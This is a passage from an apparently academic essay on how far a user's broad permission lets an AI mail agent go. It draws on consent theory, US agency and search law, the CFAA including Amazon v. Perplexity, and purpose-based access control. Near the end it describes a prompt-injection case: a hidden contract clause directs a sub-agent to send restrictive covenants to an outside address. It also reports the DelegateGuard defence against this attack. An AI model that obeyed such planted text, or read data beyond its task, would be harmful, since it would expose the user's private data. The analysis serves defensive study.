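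A company that offers a mail agent is in Beth's position. If users could disown a broad grant whenever they disliked what the agent did with it, any use of their mail would be risky for the company, and companies might stop offering agents that people want. The user also knows what her mailbox contains, while the agent may have to look to find out, and she can type "stay out of the medical folder" in a few seconds. Simmons holds that ignorance can defeat consent, but only when it isn't negligent, and a user who doesn't read a short, clear screen has arguably been negligent. On this argument, someone who wants limits should state them, and an agent that hears of none may use what she has given it.

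This is the best argument for treating the grant as consent, and much of it seems right. An agent should be able to rely on what its user visibly did, without worrying that she secretly meant something else. But the argument shows only that some public behaviour must be enough for consent, not that clicking "Allow" is enough for every use of the mailbox.

Bolinger sets two conditions that a behaviour must meet. Under *publicity*, the community must generally know that the behaviour signals consent to the action. Most people know that clicking "Allow" lets a program into their mail, but it is much less clear that they know it to signal agreement to everything the program might do there. Under *burdens*, everyone must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden when they don't consent. Bolinger measures this burden over a whole life and weighs it against the value of being able to consent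 in that way.

The receiver must also follow its best evidence about what the person intended. If a mistake would seriously harm that person and a clearer signal is easy to get, the receiver must get one. In Bolinger's example, friendliness and apparent flirting don't entitle someone to assume consent to intimacy, because asking is easy. The same duty applies to a mail agent, since nearly all the harm from opening the wrong letters falls on the owner and the agent can ask first.

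### When the user had no narrower option

With an all-or-nothing screen, a user can avoid the click only by doing without the agent. As long as she wants to keep some of her mail private, she must also do without every other mail agent that needs the same permission. That is a lot to give up for a signal that mainly saves the agent from asking a question. Bolinger's conditions are easier to meet for everyday matters, where mistakes do little harm and informal signals are useful, so the click may be enough for opening a folder of newsletters but not the medical folder.

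A supporter of the grant can reply that the user could tell the agent, in ordinary sentences, about limits the consent screen left out. This helps when she can foresee the problem. But to protect everything she would rather keep private, she might have to list the medical letters, the correspondence with her divorce lawyer, her sister's confidences and several folders she has forgotten. She would also have to remember the list whenever she set up a new agent.

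The owner's duty to speak up is more reasonable when her objection is unusual. Ichikawa argues that Dougherty's principle is too demanding for receivers of consent in such cases. If patients in some region might object to foreign-trained doctors, the principle would require each of those doctors to have evidence of a patient's attitude before the patient's consent covered the procedure. A mail agent would likewise need evidence that the owner didn't mind which country its developer was based in. It seems fairer to expect her to mention an objection to something the task ordinarily involves, such as opening the plumber's attachment, but her silence about matters unrelated to the task shouldn't count against her.

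In some settings, people have no way to signal what they consent to. An employer may connect all of a company's mailboxes to an agent without telling the staff. If an employee's sister has emailed her about a diagnosis, the sister never saw a consent screen either. *Contentment is not consent* discusses Dougherty's case of a patient and a medic who share no language. Valid consent is impossible there, however much goodwill they have, and the medic must openly justify treatment by the patient's interests. An agent might also have a good reason to read someone's email, but it shouldn't describe that reason as that person's consent.

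Widespread use doesn't make a bad signal of consent a good one either. Bolinger argues that a society's convention of treating a woman's failure to resist as sexual consent can't create permission, because avoiding the supposed signal by resisting is too difficult and dangerous. The stakes are far lower with access to a mailbox, but the same reasoning applies. If every developer began to treat "Allow" as agreement to any use, users would know how developers interpreted the click, but it would be no easier to avoid.

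Bolinger's account also determines who should bear the consequences of a mistake about consent. In a *reasonable* error, the person caused the misunderstanding by sending a clear signal that she could easily have avoided, so she bears at least some of the consequences. In a *rational* error, the other party had good grounds for believing that she consented, but she sent no such signal. In Bolinger's example of a rational error, a doctor operates after a nurse wrongly reports seeing the patient sign the consent form. The doctor may be blameless but has still wronged the patient and owes compensation.

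Suppose an agent opens a user's medical folder because 95% of similar users would approve. If this user is among the other 5%, the agent has made a rational error, and whoever operates the agent should bear the loss. If she had typed "look wherever you like and don't ask me", the error would have been reasonable, and she would have to accept much of the loss.

### Questions for a particular use

An agent that wants to rely on implied consent can put three questions to each use of its access:

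- *Does the request need it?* Asking for something is a way of consenting to it, so the request supports the steps that it requires.
- *Would both parties take it as understood?* The user may not have noticed everything that her request entails, and a private prediction by the agent can't fill that gap.
- *Could she have refused it separately?* If not, the fact that she didn't refuse it tells the agent almost nothing.

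A use can be acceptable without a yes to all three questions. Opening the plumber's attachment is an easy case. The agent must open it to be sure it has found the invoice, and anyone who asks for an invoice expects this. Those two answers are enough, even though the owner probably couldn't have refused access to attachments on the consent screen.

If the search fails, the agent could email the plumber for another copy. That would be useful, but the owner asked it to find the invoice, and some people would be annoyed to learn that software had written to their plumber. If she granted a separate, optional permission to send email, she has probably agreed to let the agent send some messages, though perhaps not this one, so it should show her a draft first.

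If the permission screen offered only the whole mailbox, an agent that reads the user's medical folder on the off chance that the plumber's invoice is there fails all three tests. It passes them if she says that the plumber fitted a shower rail after her operation and that she filed his invoice with the hospital papers. The request now needs the folder, she has pointed the agent to it, and she and the agent would both understand that it may search the folder for the plumber's name. Her permission doesn't extend to reading the surgeon's letters beside the invoice, because the request doesn't need them.

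An explicit refusal overrides all three answers. *Contentment is not consent* notes that an objection has force even when the person who makes it couldn't have given valid consent. So a user who clicked "allow all" without reading it can still tell the agent to stay out of the medical folder, and her earlier carelessness doesn't justify ignoring her.

The question about shared understanding will cause the most trouble. Woodard complains that Dougherty's account gives little guidance when the two sides disagree about what was reasonable, and this test has the same weakness. When the two sides honestly disagree about whether something was understood, it usually wasn't, but a user may also claim to be surprised by something she fully expected.

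## How the law treats use beyond the purpose of a grant

Courts often have to decide how to treat someone who had permission to do one thing and used it to do another. For example, an assistant might read files he was only asked to move, or a friend might borrow a car for an errand and drive it to the coast. US law has no single rule for these cases. A judge may interpret the permission narrowly when the person who gave it complains about someone she trusted, but broadly when an injured stranger needs compensation or a prosecutor seeks a prison sentence.

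### Authority between principal and agent

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's "manifestations", that she wants him to take the action. The principal is the person he acts for, and her manifestations are what she says and does. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, part of an online law textbook, divides this definition into two tests: whether the belief is reasonable, and whether it is based on the principal's manifestations.

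Suppose an agent opens a medical folder because 95% of similar users would approve. The agent probably fails the test about manifestations, since its belief about what this user wants comes from other people's wishes and not from anything this user said or did.

Implied authority is actual authority that the principal hasn't stated expressly. Under §2.02 of the Restatement, an agent may do what the principal's manifestations designate or imply, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of a customer who hires a mechanic to repair her brakes. She doesn't have to authorise him to use a half-inch socket or to turn it in a particular direction, but she hasn't authorised him to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

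Suppose the mailbox owner had hired a human assistant, given him her password and asked him for the plumber's March invoice. A court could apply §2.02 in four steps:

1. *What did she say and do?* She asked for an invoice and handed over a password. Both are manifestations, but the password opens every folder, so it reveals little about which ones she had in mind.
2. *What did she designate or imply?* She designated finding the invoice. She implied opening the messages that look like it, along with their attachments.
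3. *What else is necessary or incidental to her objective?* The assistant has to search her ordinary mail and perhaps the spam folder. If a clinic's bill appears in the results, seeing its subject line is incidental to the search. Reading the medical letters is neither necessary nor incidental while there are likelier places to look.
4. *How would a reasonable assistant understand her?* Section 2.02 refers to a reasonable person in the agent's position who takes account of the context and of his duty to the principal. He would know that medical letters are sensitive and that she could answer a question.

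If the invoice isn't in the ordinary mail, the assistant can argue that he needed to look in the medical folder. A court might accept this if she had told him to do whatever was necessary to find the invoice. Otherwise, he would have trouble explaining why he didn't ask her first.

The assistant's authority depends on what he reasonably understands the owner to want, so it can cover something she did not want. If she writes "check the house folders" and one of them is called "House and health", he may reasonably open it, even if she was thinking of another folder. On this point, agency law is close to the evidential account of consent.

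His belief must also be reasonable when he acts, which matters for standing grants. Under the American Law Institute's rules, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. So a password he was given two years ago may no longer entitle him to read what has arrived since. If the owner tells him to stay out of a folder, her instruction takes effect as soon as he has notice of it, even if the password still works.

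Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within his actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. A separate duty forbids him to use her confidential information for his own purposes or a third party's. An assistant who reads the medical letters while honestly searching for the invoice breaches §8.09 if the search went beyond his authority, but he doesn't breach the duty on confidential information, because he is working for her. The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as letting him sell information from her mail. Her consent counts only if he has disclosed the material facts and it concerns a specific act, or a type of act she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course, so a click on "allow all" would rarely be enough.

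The limits of an agent's authority also affect who pays legal costs. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that a principal must cover those the agent incurs by acting within that authority.

An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that he may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose the owner has let her assistant handle the plumber's messages for months, then privately tells him to buy nothing. If he orders a new boiler from her address, the plumber may reasonably believe the order is hers, and she may have to pay for it. The assistant still had no actual authority to place the order, and she can hold him responsible.

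A valid access token resembles apparent authority. A mail service has good reason to honour the token because the account owner approved it, and will keep honouring it after her wishes change, just as apparent authority can outlast actual authority. But the doctrine protects outsiders who rely on appearances, not an agent who knows his instructions. An AI agent that treats a successful login as proof of permission is therefore relying on a rule meant to protect others, such as the mail service.

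Agency law also defines scope more broadly when an outsider is harmed. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Conduct falls outside that scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If the assistant broke into the plumber's own account to get the invoice, he would have exceeded his authority but arguably stayed within the scope of his employment, because he did it for his employer.

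### Permission to enter and search

In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a police officer stopped Enio Jimeno's car, said he suspected it contained narcotics, and asked to search it. Jimeno agreed. The officer opened a folded paper bag on the floor and found a kilogram of cocaine. Jimeno argued that his consent to a search of the car didn't cover the bag.

The Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two. It held that consent covers what a typical reasonable person would have understood it to cover from the exchange, and that the stated object of a search generally defines its scope. The officer had said he was looking for drugs, and people usually carry drugs in a container. The Court added that someone who agrees to a search of his trunk has probably not agreed to let the police break open a locked briefcase inside it.

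*Jimeno* offers weak support for an agent that opens the medical folder to look for a plumber's invoice. The owner did name the invoice as the object of the search, and an invoice could be anywhere, but a folder of clinic letters is a much less likely place for one than a bag on the floor of a car is for drugs. The closest equivalent of the locked briefcase would be a password-protected attachment.

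In dissent, Justice Marshall argued that people expect more privacy in a closed container than in the car around it, and that the officer could simply have asked about the bag. He suspected the majority was really worried that people would say no. The majority pointed out that a suspect can limit his consent himself. People now make nearly the same two arguments about whether an AI agent should ask or its user should state limits.

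In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police officers without a warrant took a drug-sniffing dog onto a homeowner's front porch. By custom, any visitor may walk up to a house, knock, wait briefly and leave if nobody answers. The Court held by five votes to four that this implied licence did not cover bringing the dog to search for drugs, because a licence is limited "not only to a particular area but also to a specific purpose". The officers were standing where any visitor could stand, but they had come to search. Justice Scalia added that a driver who lets an officer check a tip about a body in the trunk has not agreed to a search of the trunk for narcotics.

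Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that the licence had limits of place and time but thought the officers had kept within them. In his view, police may approach a front door to gather evidence, as they do when they knock hoping to get a resident to talk.

On the majority's reasoning, an agent can exceed its permission without opening the medical folder. If it reads the owner's ordinary messages to her sister to work out whether the owner is ill, it is allowed to access those messages, but she never allowed it to use them for that purpose. Data protection law has a similar but broader principle.

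Neither case applies directly to a mail agent. Both concern the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches by the government, and in each the court was deciding whether prosecutors could use evidence. *Jardines* also relies on a custom so familiar that, as Scalia remarked, Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters follow it without difficulty. Mail agents are too new for a comparable custom to have developed.

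### Three rules for a borrowed car

Courts have had to be more exact about borrowed cars. A typical US car insurance policy covers anyone who drives with the owner's permission. When a borrower crashes somewhere he was not supposed to be, the court must decide whether he still had permission, and the answer depends on which of three rules the state follows. Suppose someone lends a friend a car to collect a prescription from a pharmacy two miles away:

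| Rule | The friend makes a short detour for coffee | The friend drives 100 miles to the coast | The same approach to the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial permission: once the owner lends the car, any use short of theft is permitted | Covered | Covered | The agent may open anything it can reach |
| Minor deviation: permission survives a small departure but not a substantial one | Covered | Not covered | The agent may check a likely match in another folder but may not read through the medical letters |
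| Conformity: permission ends when the borrower leaves the agreed use | Not covered | Not covered | The agent may search only as the request describes |

Each rule matches one of the three views of a broad grant. The initial permission rule matches the view that a grant permits any use, the conformity rule matches the view that only the request counts, and the minor deviation rule matches the middle view.

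In *Matits v. Nationwide* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted the initial permission rule so that people injured on the road would have an insurer to claim from, and to spare courts disputes over how far a borrower had strayed from the permitted use. States that use the rule did not adopt it because owners usually approve of where borrowers take their cars. An owner may be rightly furious about a trip while her insurer pays the victim. The rule is therefore poor support for an agent that claims its user consented to everything, because a court may treat a use as permitted to protect a stranger even though the owner never wanted it.

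The minor deviation rule best fits a dispute between an owner and her agent, but courts applying it have considered how far and for how long the borrower of a car strayed, as well as why he had it. Distance and time are poor measures of deviation in a mailbox, where opening one biopsy report takes less than a second and may reveal more than an hour spent in a folder of newsletters. A court would need to measure the deviation by what the agent exposed.

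Conformity, which holds an agent to the exact wording of a request, offers the most protection in theory. Few users would want it, because the agent might have to stop at the first attachment the request didn't mention.

### When misusing access is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or "exceeds authorized access". For fifteen years, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether using a valid login for a forbidden purpose could break this law.

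In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), Jacob Citrin, an employee who was leaving to start his own business, permanently erased files from his work laptop before returning it. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied agency law and held that his disloyalty had ended his agency relationship, and with it his authority to use the laptop. In *United States v. John* (2010), an account manager at Citigroup gave customers' details to her half-brother for use in fraud. The Fifth Circuit held that an employer's limits on how staff may use information can also limit their authorized access, at least when they use the information to commit a crime.

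The Ninth Circuit disagreed with both. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), an employee of a treatment centre had emailed its documents to his personal account. The court held that his authorization lasted until his employer withdrew it, whatever he intended to do with the documents. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), employees of a recruitment firm downloaded confidential contacts to help a former colleague start a rival business. They were allowed to use the database but not to share its contents. The court held that the CFAA covers violations of restrictions on access, not restrictions on use. It warned that under a broader reading, employees who visited a sudoku website at work might be committing a federal crime.

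The Supreme Court settled most of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to search a database of licence plates for law enforcement purposes. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance paid him about $5,000 to look up a woman's plate, and he did so with his own login. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, but the Court reversed the conviction 6–3.

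The case depended on the word "so" in the statute, under which a person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to get information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered the circumstances, and that an officer entitled to see a record for police work wasn't entitled to see it for money. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, read it as referring only to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer that the person has permission to access. The test was whether Van Buren could enter that part of the system, which she called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. He could, so his motive was irrelevant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person breaks the law by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, but not by taking permitted information for an improper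 purpose.

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that what someone is entitled to do ordinarily depends on the circumstances. For example, a valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. The majority replied that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", including sending a personal email from a work computer.

*Van Buren* is the strongest legal authority for equating what an agent may do with what the system lets it do. The owner's token opens every folder to the agent, including the medical one. There are also good practical reasons to base the rule on permissions rather than purpose. An outsider can check a permission setting much more easily than a purpose, and people need to know in advance what will get them into trouble.

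But *Van Buren* concerned what Congress had made a crime. The majority acknowledged that Van Buren had plainly violated his department's policy, and nothing in its reasoning would have stopped the department from dismissing him. An assistant who reads medical letters with a valid password may commit no crime under the CFAA and still breach his duty under §8.09. Judges have reason to read a criminal statute narrowly even when they disapprove of what the defendant did, because a broad reading would expose millions of people to prosecution. Allowing a principal to complain that her own agent went too far doesn't create that danger. *Citrin* conflated breach of duty with crime by using a rule about loyalty to define a crime, but the rule may still be sound in agency law.

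Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined the majority in both *Jardines*, which accepted a purpose limit on the licence to approach a front door, and *Van Buren*, which rejected one in the CFAA. Their votes are consistent if whether purpose limits a grant depends on the legal question.

A footnote in *Van Buren* leaves open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. If words are enough, a user who types "stay out of the medical folder" may have lowered a gate. She would still struggle to sue. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a civil claim under the CFAA requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and having someone read her letters would rarely cost her that much.

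The gates test is also fairer to people who can build gates. A police department can ask for a database that requires a case number before each search, but a mailbox owner has to accept the scopes that Google offers.

### Software that is not a legal agent

All these rules developed for people. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law, and quotes the Restatement's comment that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) traces the difficulty to the definition of agency, which requires the agent to agree to act under the principal's control, something software cannot do.

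Kolt therefore uses agency law as an "analytic lens" without claiming that it applies. One problem this lens reveals, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) puts it in summary, is that it can be unclear what the principal manifested and how much discretion the agent has. In the version published by the Notre Dame Law Review, Kolt (2026) also warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. The risk of losing his job or being sued helps keep a human assistant out of the medical folder, but it doesn't deter software.

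Treating AI systems as full legal agents could even make matters worse. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Under that rule, a company that deployed an agent might escape liability when the agent strayed furthest from its task. According to Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, one aim of the doctrine is to keep people from avoiding the consequences of their choices by acting through others, and this outcome would defeat that aim.

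US law seems to be moving towards holding the people behind an agent responsible. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that accountability generally falls on those people and organisations, and that a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously. Some scholars would go further and give the software itself duties. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would be legal actors with duties but not legal persons, and would refuse illegal instructions from their principals.

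Section 2.02 can still be useful even if it does not bind the software. A developer can build an agent to do what a reasonable assistant would understand the user to want, and can promise the user this in their contract. She would then have a claim against the developer if the agent read her medical letters, even if the law treats the agent as only a program.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even when a user has clearly authorised an agent to act for her on a website, the website's owner may not want it there. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer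 Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its California equivalent.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) says a central question was whether the user's consent was enough or the website's terms controlled. Chesney found that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever permission the user had given. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its members' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has banned him, his friend's permission to open the box doesn't entitle him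 to return.

Perplexity appealed. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. It did not choose between the user's permission and Amazon's refusal. According to Rijo, the assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges read that word as meaning a person and classed the assistant as a tool, so the user was the one entering Amazon's system.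 The court looked only at who entered, which Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* contrasts with the familiar question of whether a gate is up or down.

The judges kept their ruling narrow, stating, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

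Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had trimmed the suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal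 Bid*).

Amazon has meanwhile turned to its contracts with shoppers. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that those conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. A shopper who sends Muse to Amazon may therefore be giving permission that she has promised Amazon not to give. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, would instead presume that agents are authorised.

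Neither ruling on the injunction depended on whether the assistant had done more than its user asked. If the assistant had done more, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would be harder to apply. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy detergent on an Amazon account she shares with her husband, and it gets into a part of the account that he has locked. The user did not intentionally enter that part, the agent is a tool, and the developer's servers never contacted Amazon's. Perhaps nobody has "accessed" the locked part in the sense the CFAA requires, and the husband would have to rely on contract or tort law.

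## Tying an agent's authority to a purpose

Reasons for using data matter a great deal under European data protection law, whereas after *Van Buren* a police officer's reasons for opening a record make no difference under the CFAA. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. An organisation that wants to use data for something new, without fresh consent or a law that allows it, must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which covers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Suppose a company's mail agent comes across a clinic letter while looking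 for an invoice, and the company uses the letter to advertise health insurance. The company would almost certainly fail the test, because the new purpose has no link with the old one and health data is especially sensitive. But the test only compares purposes, so it doesn't settle whether opening the letter was part of looking for the invoice.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions on sharing it. A clinic sends a patient her biopsy report in confidence, so an agent that forwarded it to her plumber would break those norms, even though she writes to both. The theory needs settled norms, however, and mail agents are too new to have many. *Privacy through Accountability*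 describes a logic based on the theory. Its developers used this logic to formalise the US rules on medical privacy. Their algorithm can automatically check some conditions against a log, such as those about timing, but someone has to check conditions about purposes by other means.

### From labels to plans

Computer scientists first handled purposes as labels. In Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li's purpose-based access control, an administrator attaches permitted purposes to data, each request includes a purpose, and the software checks whether they match. *PuRBAC*, a related model, assigns permissions to the roles in an organisation according to purpose. A mailbox built this way might label clinic letters "health" and block an agent whose purpose is "find invoice" from reading them.

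If the owner hasn't labelled the letters, though, the agent can open the medical folder and give "find invoice" as its reason. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) says that such policies usually treat a purpose as a bare identifier with no defined meaning, and calls this one of their most serious problems. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing criticize earlier methods for assuming that someone has already labelled each action with its purpose, and for offering only intuition as a guide to the labelling.

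Under one proposed definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. In the main example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that uses a new technique to find bone damage in X-rays. He sends a patient's record there and says he did it to reach a diagnosis, but he also stood to profit. An auditor can ask whether a physician who cared only about the diagnosis would have sent the record. If he sent it before taking the X-ray, the practice had nothing to examine, so sending it can't have been for diagnosis. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, sending the record added nothing to the diagnosis.

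An action can be for a purpose without being *necessary* for it. A physician who could reach a diagnosis by consulting a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan doesn't need either one in particular, but whichever he chooses is for the diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore require only that the action not be redundant, meaning that dropping it and keeping the rest of the plan would serve the purpose less well. The same applies to an agent that could find an invoice by searching for the plumber's name or his firm's name.

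To make this exact, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results are partly random. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function t that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward r_p(s, a) that measures how well action a in state s serves purpose p. A plan σ picks one action for each state, and its value is

V(σ, s) = r_p(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′), summed over every next state s′.

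The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes earlier rewards count for more. A person plans for p if she follows a plan with the highest possible value. An ordinary model of this kind allows pointless actions after the last reward, because they don't lower the plan's value, so Tschantz and colleagues add a requirement that excludes them.

An auditor can check compliance with two kinds of rule about purpose. A prohibitive rule forbids using information for a named purpose, as when Yahoo told its email users that it did not use their stored messages for marketing. An exclusivity rule allows only the purposes it lists, as US medical privacy law does. If a broad grant of access permits everything by default, only prohibitive rules protect a mailbox owner, and she must think of each unwelcome use in advance. She doesn't need to do this if the grant covers only finding an invoice, because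 it is then an exclusivity rule.

Tschantz and colleagues also surveyed people about how they understand the word "purpose". The answers matched their planning definition much more closely than an earlier definition, on which an action is for a purpose if it improves how well that purpose is satisfied. The two definitions differ when luck affects the result. If an agent reads medical letters out of something like curiosity and happens to find the invoice, the reading helped the search but was never part of a plan to find the invoice. An agent that checks the spam folder and finds nothing was still looking for the invoice. The survey is evidence of what people mean by the word, though, and people may agree that an action was for a purpose and still object to it.

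### The invoice search as a plan

As an illustration, suppose there is a 90% chance that the plumber's invoice is in the ordinary mail, a 6% chance that it is in the spam folder, a 1% chance that it is in the medical folder, and a 3% chance that it is nowhere in the mailbox. Searching one place takes one step and always finds the invoice if it is there. The agent scores 1 for finding it on the first step, and each step of delay multiplies the score by 0.9.

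| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mail, then spam, then stop | 0.954 |
| Ordinary mail, then spam, then the medical folder if the invoice is still missing | 0.962 |
| The same, but reading the medical letters even after finding the invoice | 0.962 |
| The medical folder, then ordinary mail, then spam | 0.869 |

An agent that starts with the medical folder isn't following the best plan for finding an invoice, so an auditor could conclude that it opened the folder for some other reason. An agent that reads the medical letters after finding the invoice does no worse at its task, but the reading is redundant, so the extra requirement excludes it. Both results seem right.

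In the second row, opening the medical folder as a last resort raises the score, so by this definition it is for the purpose of finding the invoice. The owner might still object strongly. The plan includes this step because the reward gives no weight to her privacy. A designer could subtract a penalty for exposing the letters. Once the other searches have failed, there is a 25% chance that the invoice is in the medical folder, so any penalty above a quarter of the reward for finding the invoice would remove that step. Most people would probably set the penalty far higher. But the owner never mentioned a penalty, and an agent that has to guess one is in the same position as the robot that met lava its designer hadn't thought of.

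A purpose can therefore rule out a lot of reading unrelated to the task, but it doesn't determine on its own what an agent may do for the task. That depends on how much the principal would mind, so the agent should ask before it opens the folder.

The auditor also sees only actions, and a person may perform exactly the same actions for different purposes, as Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) point out in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. An agent that reads the owner's messages to her sister because the sister recommended the plumber leaves the same log as one that reads them to find out whether the owner is ill. The auditor can sometimes show that an action could not have served the permitted purpose, but can never be certain that it did. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), by the same researchers, extends their account from actions to the use of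 information, with a model in which the planner doesn't know everything about its situation. That is closer to a mailbox search, where an agent opens a message because it doesn't know what the message contains.

### Grants that can only shrink

Most recent designs for AI agents limit the agent's access rather than solve planning problems. Ordinary software outside the language model refuses any action that breaks the limits. Many of these designs address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An honest but overeager agent that reads too much is a different problem, but the same limits can restrain it.

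Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, start from a task in which a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract and the agent passes the formatting to a second agent. A clause hidden in the contract tells whoever formats it to send all restrictive covenants to an outside address. DelegateGuard describes each agent's authority as a grant

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

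which records the holder h, the purpose p, the labels L of the data it may carry, the operations O it may perform, the destinations S it may send data to, the number of further times d it may pass authority on, and whether someone has revoked the grant (r). When one agent delegates to another, the new grant must fall within the old one:

p′ ≼ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d.

The formatting agent may transform text and send it to the user, but it has no permission to send anything elsewhere, so the software blocks the message to the outside address. If the user cancels the task, her grant ends, along with every grant derived from it. With a standing grant, an agent that resumes late could continue a task she had already cancelled.

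In the basic test, DelegateGuard blocked 45 of 45 attacks and allowed 45 of 45 legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues say that any correct implementation of the rules would do this by construction. Their tests with language models are more informative. Two small open models followed the planted instructions in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every resulting action. When agents exchanged messages over several turns and could retry after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents still completed all the legitimate tasks.

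The purpose in these grants is a path such as "contract.summarize/format", which falls within "contract.summarize" because it begins with the same words. An agent that stated a misleading purpose gained nothing, because the limits on its data and destinations stayed the same. This is good for security, but it suggests that the lists of data and destinations provide most of the protection and that the purpose itself adds little.

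### Whose words set the limits

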